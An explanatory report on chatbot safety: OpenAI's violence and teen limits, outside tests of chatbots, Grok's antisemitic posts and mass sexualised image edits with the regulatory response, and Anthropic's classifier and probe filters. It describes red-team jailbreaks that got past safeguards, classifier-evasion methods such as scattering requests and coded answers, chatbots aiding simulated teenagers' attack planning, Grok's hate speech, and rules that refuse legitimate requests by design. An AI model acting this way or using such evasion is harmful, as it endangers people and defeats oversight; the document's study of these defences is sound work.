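On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced further restrictions that would begin rolling out within weeks. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) described the main ones. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, even if the information is available elsewhere online. It will not reconstruct an attack, explain how the attacker obtained weapons or compare attacks in detail by the harm they caused. People can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to recognise warning signs.

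Other limits depend on the user. If recent chats contain signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with any information that could be misused. OpenAI is working to apply the same stricter limits to everyone it predicts to be under 18, whether or not they have shown violent intent. These users will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when their questions look harmless.

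ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on alerts for pauses too.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. With over a billion weekly users, that is at most a few referrals for every ten million people. But it is impossible to tell from this number whether OpenAI refers too many people or too few. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges.

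OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories as evidence. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. He was therefore arrested around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the start of the quarter whose total it used his case to illustrate.

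The man's lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, it would be hard to tell from the messages whether he was developing a plan, writing fiction or responding to the chatbot's suggestions.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of chats it ends or the error rate of its age predictions. Without such figures, readers will have little to compare between the first report and the second.

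### Two outside tests of requests for violence

CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025, after OpenAI's retraining but before the launch of automatic age prediction. They posed as 13-year-olds in 18 scenarios, half set in the United States and half in Ireland. *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* describes how each simulated teenager first showed clear signs of distress, then asked about past acts of violence, and finally about targets and weapons.

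Eight of the ten chatbots, apparently including ChatGPT, were typically willing to help plan violent attacks. Android Authority's *Only one major AI chatbot actively pushed back on violent attack planning* names Claude and Snapchat's My AI as the exceptions, and only Claude actively discouraged the supposed attackers. Across all the chatbots, about 75% of responses gave actionable help and about 12% discouraged violence, according to Particle.news' *New Report Finds Most Major Chatbots Aided Teens in Planning Violent Attacks*.

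This test fits the problem OpenAI had described well. A question about a past attack or a weapon may be homework, but a distressed 13-year-old who asks about both in one conversation should cause alarm. The chatbots had access to the earlier messages. OpenAI's October 2026 rules restrict the middle steps of this sequence, whether or not the company had the test in mind. The percentages come from scripted conversations that grew steadily more worrying, so they don't measure how often chatbots help real teenagers plan attacks.

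In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested whether a determined person could get a feasible attack plan from the most used chatbots. It tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, each on one of two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO assigned the scenarios at random and identified the platforms only by letter in its results.

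All four produced a plan in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November. The investigators used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible. The safeguards reacted every time, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques.

The results cover only two platforms per scenario and identify them only by letter, so nobody can use them to rank the companies or calculate a failure rate. They do show that a persistent adult could defeat several layers of safeguards on each platform. The information was already available, but the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. That speed is the best argument for OpenAI's decision to restrict details that people can find elsewhere.

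### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had run a full set of tests on ChatGPT's teenage accounts in July and early August 2026. When ChatGPT for Teens appeared, the testers confirmed that their accounts were in the new mode and repeated the prompts on the same kinds of accounts. They used more than 4,000 prompts in total. On 7 October, the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

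Some of ChatGPT's protections worked, including its refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. But across several mental-health conditions, it failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought were needed. It fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of the five most serious harms. It still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person, although OpenAI's rules for minors prohibit the model from suggesting that it has feelings for them.

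The parental alerts did worse. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute inferred that the system responds more to a user's history than to the severity of a message. Waiting for a pattern would reduce false alarms, but a parent who has just linked an account would reasonably expect an explicit statement about suicide to trigger an alert.

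Age prediction also failed. During many days of testing, ChatGPT never moved accounts registered to adults to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Later that month OpenAI said it had strengthened the system, which now keeps checking for new signals.

OpenAI rejected the findings, arguing in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. That could explain the missing alerts on new accounts. It explains the missed crisis referrals much less well, because those depend on ChatGPT's replies to the teenager rather than on a parent's settings.

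The institute takes money from technology companies, including OpenAI, and Common Sense Media helped advise OpenAI on its parental controls. Neither connection seems to have softened the verdict. Other parts of ChatGPT may have changed between the two rounds, so the institute cannot be sure the new mode caused every difference it found.

The missed referrals compare poorly with the 91% compliance that OpenAI had reported for suicide and self-harm a year earlier. Together, the two figures suggest that success on the company's own test did not extend to all the crises a teenager might bring to ChatGPT. They don't prove that the retraining lost its effect, because they come from different prompts, models and standards.

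### Privacy, misplaced adults and over-restriction

Most of these corrections require OpenAI to watch its users more closely. A filter can block a message without keeping a record of it, but age prediction, safety summaries and police referrals all depend on what a person has written or done over time. People tell ChatGPT things they have told nobody else, and some may stop if they expect a stranger to read them. OpenAI replies that its reviewers have limited access under confidentiality rules, that parents do not see transcripts and that it contacts outsiders only in a small number of serious cases.

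Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* questions OpenAI's premise that safety and privacy must conflict. It accepts that the premise is "not entirely wrong", since people have used child safety as a pretext for weakening privacy before. But some safety measures need very little surveillance. For example, training a model to respond better to suicidal users protects both adults and children, without anyone having to know a user's age.

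Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can correct the error, but they have to prove their age to Persona, an outside company that OpenAI uses for verification. Users can also appeal bans, though an appeal is less help to someone whom OpenAI has already reported to the police.

The new violence rules will block some legitimate work, such as a historian's research into how a past attacker obtained weapons or a journalist's comparison of two attacks. OpenAI says the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Ignoring the stated reason makes the rules harder to evade, because users can easily invent one, but it also means the rules refuse some legitimate requests by design. The weapons rule likewise blocks a 16-year-old's innocent question about a burglar alarm.

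Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), published before that demand, compares such a ban to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until adulthood. OpenAI says nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. That is a real benefit, but the figure does not measure how many of them also turn to ChatGPT when they are in distress. Common Sense Media says three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, including emotional support.

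## Grok's hateful posts and sexualised images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started with few safeguards and made that a selling point, whereas OpenAI responded to its failures by adding one safeguard after another. xAI promoted its chatbot Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". The state of Virginia later used that line against xAI in court, as Rankin reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (2026).

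Grok also replies publicly to users who address it in threads on X, Musk's social network. Thousands of people may see a hateful post from Grok before anyone at xAI does, whereas a flattering answer from ChatGPT reaches one person.

### Unauthorised edits

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of the Grok account on X, and Grok began posting about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the unauthorised edit had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The Decoder noted that xAI had given much the same explanation in February, after Grok briefly censored certain sources.

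Whoever made the May edit got around xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without a review. It also began publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and said a team would watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. These measures made an unauthorized edit less likely but did nothing about edits that xAI approved or made by accident.

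### Sixteen hours in July

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI updated Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). Fortune reported that xAI also required such claims to be substantiated and told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased.

At about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI made a second change, updating software that helps to assemble Grok's instructions. By xAI's account, the update accidentally restored a set of instructions that the company had stopped using. On Tuesday, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes unprovoked. xAI noticed bad replies that morning and disabled Grok's account after the update had been live for 16 hours, which would be about 3 pm.

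xAI then ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see which part matters. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three instructions that xAI blamed. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The last was "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", with a request not to repeat what the post had already said.

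According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its "core values" and to go along with hate speech already in a thread when it should have refused. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new prompt.

xAI had also deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the public prompt late on Tuesday, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*. That line is not among the three that xAI blamed. The timing supports xAI, because the line was in place by 6 July and the worst posts came on the 8th. But it is close in meaning to the old instruction about offending people, and both were active on the day. Without the results of the ablations, outsiders cannot tell how much the public line contributed.

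Within a week, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" again. When asked for its surname, the new Grok 4 model searched the web and repeated the name from a viral meme about the July posts. When users asked what it thought about a subject, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI corrected both faults by editing the prompt again, and Willison highlighted a new line that required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". The Decoder reported that Grok 4's prompt again allowed politically incorrect statements if Grok could support them, although xAI had just removed that permission from Grok 3.

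### Why a few lines could outweigh training

xAI said that the July fault was independent of the underlying language model. If so, the weights were the same on Monday and Tuesday, and only the text around each user's message had changed.

Safety training had made hateful replies unlikely but still possible. Companies also train models to follow the operator's instructions, so the old instructions conflicted with the safety training. In a thread full of extremist posts, a model that obeys an instruction to match the tone will produce more extremism. Bing's quarrels escalated in a similar way, although Bing had no instruction to match the tone.

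Suppose the odds of a hateful reply in a hateful thread are 1 to 10,000, and each of the three lines multiplies those odds by ten. Together, the lines raise the odds to 1 to 10, so about 9% of replies are hateful. In an ordinary thread with starting odds of 1 to a billion, the same lines raise them only to 1 to a million, so an engineer who tested the new instructions on ordinary posts would see nothing wrong. Removing any one line would cut the rate in the hateful thread to about 1%, the kind of drop an ablation is designed to detect. These numbers are invented, and real instructions may not combine so neatly.

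System prompts also have limits. The New York Times compared Grok's answers to political questions over time and found that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of them to the right. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination, according to The Decoder, so the edits did not override everything it had learned in training.

The effect of an instruction is also hard to judge by reading it. OpenAI had told GPT-4o in ChatGPT's prompt to match the user's vibe, and concluded that this line had not caused the sycophancy of April 2025. xAI blamed a very similar line for some of Grok's worst posts. The effect depends on the model, the other instructions and the conversation, so a company has to test each edit on the threads most likely to go wrong.

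An output filter could have stopped many of the July posts regardless of the prompt. A moderation classifier can recognise praise for Hitler much more easily than flattery. Either xAI had no effective filter of this kind on Grok's public replies or the filter failed. The company's explanation dealt only with instructions and code.

### Millions of images in eleven days

In December 2025, xAI made Grok's image generation and editing available to all users, according to Virginia's lawsuit. Late that month, people on X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis and sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

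The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. CCDH, the campaign group that had tested chatbots with CNN, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days and classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised images of men, women or children. That share implies a total of about three million sexualised images (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*), or about 190 a minute.

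With a sample this large, chance would rarely shift the 65% by even one percentage point. CCDH's AI-assisted sorting is a more serious source of uncertainty. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports that CCDH did not assess whether the people pictured had consented. Some of the three million images may therefore have come from harmless requests by people editing their own photographs.

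CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images sexualised children. This figure is based on about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 18,500 to 28,000. Even the low end would be appalling for a mainstream product. Some later accounts have overstated the finding. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but the number is a central estimate, not a minimum, and CCDH's category is not a legal one.

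### Paying users, real people and countries

xAI's first restriction was a usage limit. On Friday 9 January 2026, it restricted Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, a date given by The Independent. Musk also promised "consequences" for people who made illegal content, according to CalMatters (2026). Payment reduces the number of users and leaves a record of who they are, which may deter some of them. It doesn't change what the tool will make. Virginia alleges that subscribers continued to create sexualised images without consent and that the limit "simply made that generation profitable".

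On 14 January, xAI added technical limits on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026) confirmed that the limits applied to all users, including paying subscribers. Reuters journalists later found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when told that the subjects had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) relayed this finding but gave no failure rate, so it is unclear how often the limits failed.

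Few signals from a user could be clearer than a statement that the person in the picture had refused consent. A text filter could have blocked those prompts without interpreting the picture.

xAI also began blocking by country. California's attorney general acknowledged that the company had blocked Grok in places where making images of people in bikinis is illegal, a later CalMatters report noted. Malaysia and Indonesia had already announced temporary bans of their own. Blocking by location makes sense for complying with local law, but it depends on where the user is and not on where the victim is. A woman in a country with a strict law gets no protection from a stranger who edits her photograph in a country without one.

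The restrictions also had to cover three products, because Grok is available inside X, in a separate app and on its own website. Virginia's lawsuit alleges that people could still make nonconsensual images through the app and the website after X announced the January changes, and that the companies were slow to respond when users openly traded jailbreaks. No published test compares the three versions before and after each restriction, so the lawsuit is the main evidence of this gap.

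Restricting Grok did not remove what it had already posted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, the image remained available to anyone with its direct URL.

### An edited instruction and a new filter

In July 2025, xAI could remove the faulty instructions within minutes of identifying them. It took most of the 16 hours to notice the problem and decide to stop the account. Once the instructions were corrected, every new reply used the corrected version.

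A filter for edited photographs takes longer because someone has to decide what it should block. A picture of a woman in a bikini may be an advertisement, a holiday photograph she edited herself, or an edit a stranger made to attack her, and the pixels may be identical in all three cases. The image doesn't show whether she consented, and her age is often uncertain. Engineers also need examples to train the filter on and tests for each product that uses it. By the time they finish, millions of people may already rely on the editing feature, and some will complain that their harmless edits no longer work.

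These difficulties don't excuse leaving the tool running. Most of a filter's blocks are wrong when harmful messages are rare, but during those 11 days Grok made about 420,000 images a day, of which about 270,000 were sexualised. A crude filter that caught 95% of those and wrongly blocked 5% of the rest would have stopped about 260,000 sexualised images a day and about 7,000 others, so CCDH would have classed 97% of the blocked images as sexualised. About 14,000 sexualised images a day would still have got through.

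xAI could also have switched the feature off while it built something better. It had done this with Grok's replies in July, and Google had done it with Gemini's images of people. That would have taken a useful tool away from harmless users for a while, but it would have stopped new images immediately.

### The safety team and the company's reply

OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* says that former xAI employees criticised weakened safety measures, which Musk had reportedly encouraged. This is a short AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, so it is weak evidence of what the employees said. Vergnolle, citing the Washington Post, writes that internal documents reportedly showed two or three people on Grok's safety team for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. X may have had other staff who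 moderated posts, but two or three people could hardly have tested a new image editor thoroughly.

Virginia's lawsuit alleges that Grok's published system prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a line stating that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. The second line may have been meant innocently, to prevent over-refusal, since people often call adult women girls. But it reduces caution in a tool that alters photographs of strangers, where a mistake is especially harmful.

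xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company. In its reply to the lawsuits, it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that neither this material nor explicit images of real people made without their consent had any place on X or in Grok. It said that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it acts against accounts and notifies the police.

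The reply quoted by Rankin was to the states, not the former employees, and does not address the size of the safety team. It also fits the record poorly, because many of the requests in late December were plainly worded and made in public, and Grok's makers had advertised a "spicy mode" for explicit content. Users are responsible for choosing to make the images, but they needed little ingenuity to do it.

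### Investigations in Britain, Europe and the United States

On 12 January 2026, Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into the company that runs X. Three days later, it called X's new limits a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation.

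On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of regulation. The Online Safety Act treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other user's post. According to the law firm Katten, a chatbot can fall outside the Act if users interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. The British case is therefore about what X allowed on its platform, and not directly about how xAI built Grok.

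Ofcom's researchers planned to audit Grok on X in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. On 14 October, the regulator narrowed the case to illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child abuse material. It set aside the part about children's access to pornography for now, after X fixed a fault in its age checks unrelated to the Grok reports. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) states that Ofcom is still gathering evidence, with another update due before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

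The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission is examining in particular whether X assessed Grok's features before adding them to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December.

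California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in mid-January, two weeks after a state law against pornographic deepfakes took effect. On 16 January he ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing such images and gave it five days to confirm what it was doing about them, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). As of early December, his office did not appear to have fined or sued xAI.

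Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection law on 23 November. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and a court order barring further violations. Both complaints draw heavily on news reports, so they add less independent evidence than their length might suggest. No court has yet ruled on their claims.

From 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act also bans AI systems for "nudification", or digitally undressing people, and systems that can generate child abuse material. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the version that negotiators agreed in May covers both apps advertised for making such images and systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable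 safety measures to prevent them.

That provision addresses Grok's problem more directly than the older laws because it makes weak safeguards at release an offence in themselves. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before it had enforced the existing ones. That complaint is reasonable ten months into the Commission's investigation, although the Digital Services Act regulates X as a platform, and the new ban also covers developers whose chatbots aren't connected to a social network.

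## Anthropic's classifiers against weapons misuse

Anthropic builds filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its staff first write a constitution, a set of rules on what to allow and what to block, and a language model then turns the rules into training examples. xAI would also have had to decide in detail what to block in order to filter Grok's image edits.

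Anthropic designed its weapons classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer nearly any question it would otherwise refuse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argued in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a novice trying to make a weapon needs correct, detailed answers at many successive steps and cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Getting one answer past the safeguards is therefore of little use. A universal jailbreak is far more dangerous because it effectively removes the safeguards.

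### From written rules to training examples

The constitution for chemical weapons prohibits help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and producing them in larger quantities. It permits school chemistry, the properties of household chemicals and lists of common medications, so a question about which cleaners are dangerous to mix should pass. The list of permitted topics is meant to prevent the over-refusal that training only on harmful examples can cause.

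Anthropic produced the examples with a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. The model wrote requests in each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removed any refusals. Engineers made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, varying the system prompt and adding known jailbreak techniques. They also gave a model descriptions of known attacks and had it invent new ones. Further harmless examples came from contractors, not from users' conversations.

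When the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples and retrain the classifier. It did this in 2026 for Claude Fable 5, a model it had released with filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, and that the retrained classifier blocked far fewer harmless biology requests.

Retraining a classifier takes longer than editing the prompt of a judge like DeepSeek's. But Anthropic could correct particular weaknesses through training, and a small specialised classifier costs less to run. In Anthropic's tests, the trained classifiers stopped more attacks than three versions of a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet and caused fewer additional refusals.

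### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

The input classifier reads the user's prompt. Anthropic also trained it to block attempts to set up a code with the model, because a coded answer could get past the output classifier.

After every token, the output classifier estimates from the text so far how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If this score exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer immediately. Users can therefore read harmless answers as they appear, without waiting for a check at the end.

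Each training example has one label for the whole answer, but the classifier has to make a prediction at every token. Its training therefore minimises a sum:

loss = λ × next-token error + sum over all tokens of (error of the harm score at that token)

The first term keeps the classifier in practice at predicting text, and λ sets how much that counts.

Once the system stops an answer, it cannot undo the decision, so the outcome depends on the highest score so far, or running maximum. Suppose the scores after four words would be 0.02, 0.10, 0.65 and 0.30, and the threshold is 0.5. The answer stops at the third word, even though the fourth score would have been below the threshold. Anthropic wanted to train on the running maximum, but that would correct only the highest score in each answer, which can make training unstable. It therefore started with the individual scores and moved gradually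 to the running maximum, completing the change three quarters of the way through training.

### The tests of January 2025

Anthropic first asked people to try to break a prototype. It invited 405 participants through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and about 183 of them were active. They tried to get answers to ten prohibited questions, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted if its score for harmful detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,200 to 7,400.

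None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

In one report that at first looked like a complete success, the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but a mistake in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag. Anthropic later had a much larger failure of the same general kind.

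Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to connect these results to real weapons. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at every step is 0.6% for ten steps and about one in 27,000 for 20. They presented this only as an illustration. Real steps differ in difficulty, and an attacker could fill some gaps from a textbook.

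The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have deployed it. To make a usable version, the company trained smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and greatly expanded the list of permitted content. It tested this version automatically on questions about chemical weapons, including 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers.

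In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to produce the model's answers.

The best results for robustness and for usability came from different systems. People had attacked a prototype that refused nearly half of all traffic, while the usable version had faced only automated attacks. Sharma and colleagues had therefore not yet shown that a usable filter would also withstand skilled attackers.

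### Judging the question and answer together

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported the missing test, in which red-teamers attacked a system with separate input and output classifiers and a low refusal rate. In 695,000 attempts, they found 13 high-risk flaws, meaning attacks that drew out at least half as much detail as the unguarded model gave on more than five of eight questions. Four of these attacks were universal jailbreaks, which worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find.

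Some attacks exploited the fact that the two classifiers worked separately. An attacker could scatter a request through a long, harmless-looking text so that the input classifier did not detect it. The model could also answer in terms that seemed harmless to the output classifier, which did not have access to the question.

Disguising a request also makes it harder for the model to answer well. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would score about 25%, one such attack cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3% and another cut it to 49%. The difference worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggested that a better disguise might preserve even more of the model's ability.

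Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the question and then checks the answer in that context, a few tokens at a time. Red-teamers found two high-risk flaws in 226,000 attempts against it. One was universal and took 100 hours to find. The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the older pair of classifiers because a larger model had to read every answer.

### A cheap first stage

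To save money, Anthropic adopted a two-stage system, as OpenAI had for its biology monitor. The first classifier, about a third of the size and cost of the second, screened all traffic and passed on about 10% of it. Many false alarms were acceptable at this stage because a flag led to a check by the second classifier, not to a refusal.

With this arrangement and more efficient software, the system used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Most of that compute went to the first stage. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute each time it runs, the small first classifier uses about 0.33. The first runs on every exchange and the second on only a tenth of them, so they average 0.33 and 0.10 units per exchange, and the first accounts for 77% of the total. To save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

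### Probes as filters

A probe needs little computation of its own because it reuses values that the chat model already computes as it writes. The model produces thousands of these internal values for each token. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. For a model with 27 billion parameters (weights), a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small external classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

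A probe that scores every token has many opportunities for a false alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of triggering the probe, it would wrongly stop about 1% of harmless 1,000-token answers. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token would not be enough to flag an answer.

Another difficulty was that a harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same paragraph. If the probe were trained to predict the final verdict at every token, it would learn to give that paragraph a probability of about 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each token a weight proportional to e^score, where the score is the probe's total before conversion into a probability. A token with a score of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. Training barely penalises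 the probe for treating the opening as harmless, but penalises it heavily for a confident false alarm.

On about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract information about weapons, the probe let through roughly 1.4% of attacks, nearly as few as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it wrongly flagged more of the harmless science questions. The attacks had been collected beforehand, so this result doesn't show how well the probe would work against people who adapted to it.

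The probe and the external classifier also tended to share fewer mistakes than two external classifiers did. This matters because a second check helps less when it misses the same cases as the first, as OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 suggested. In Anthropic's final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

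### What the redesign achieved

The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results for each version. The computing cost is relative to the older system.

| System | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
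| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the lower cost. The January 2025 version added about 24% to the cost of running the chat model. If the older system added the same share, the new one would add less than 1%, so a company would have little financial reason to leave the filter off.

The refusal rate fell less than Cunningham and colleagues' main comparison suggests. They compare the new rate of 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000, with the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025, but their own table gives 0.073% for the older design. The two intermediate versions also refused slightly less than the final one. A filter that rarely refuses ordinary traffic can still refuse borderline questions much more often, as Jordan found for the input filter on Claude Opus 5.

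The evidence suggests that the newest system is more robust than the oldest, but the counts are small. If each attempt had the same chance of success against both systems, a split at least this favourable to the newest would still occur about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between rounds.

Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Participants in the rewards programme had found none for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A similar attempt might succeed against the final system. Theorists have also proved limits on what filters can catch.

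### How probes improve with the size of the model

Each new model needs a new probe. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (October 2026), Wu and Wei studied whether a developer could predict how well the next probe would work. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. Their six tasks included recognising harmful requests, jailbreaks and sycophancy. They paired each example with a nearly identical one that had the opposite label, so that a probe could not succeed by picking out alarming words.

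They measured how often a probe gives a harmless example a higher score than a harmful one. Guessing produces an error of 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect probe scores zero. For models in the Qwen2.5 family, on the task of telling true statements from false ones, the lowest error a probe could reach was close to:

lowest error = 0.15 × N^−0.22

N is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each doubling in size cuts the error by about 14%, so halving the error takes a model about 23 times as large. In other model families, each doubling cut the error by between 7% (Ministral-3) and 24% (Qwen3.5).

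With only D labelled examples, the error is higher:

error = lowest error + (0.5 − lowest error) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

The formula gives these errors for two sizes of model:

| Labelled examples | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The larger model approaches its limit with fewer examples, and going from 100,000 examples to a million would help neither model much. The formula's result typically differs from the measured error by about 0.03. Wu and Wei fitted such formulas to the smaller models in a family and predicted the error for a larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%.

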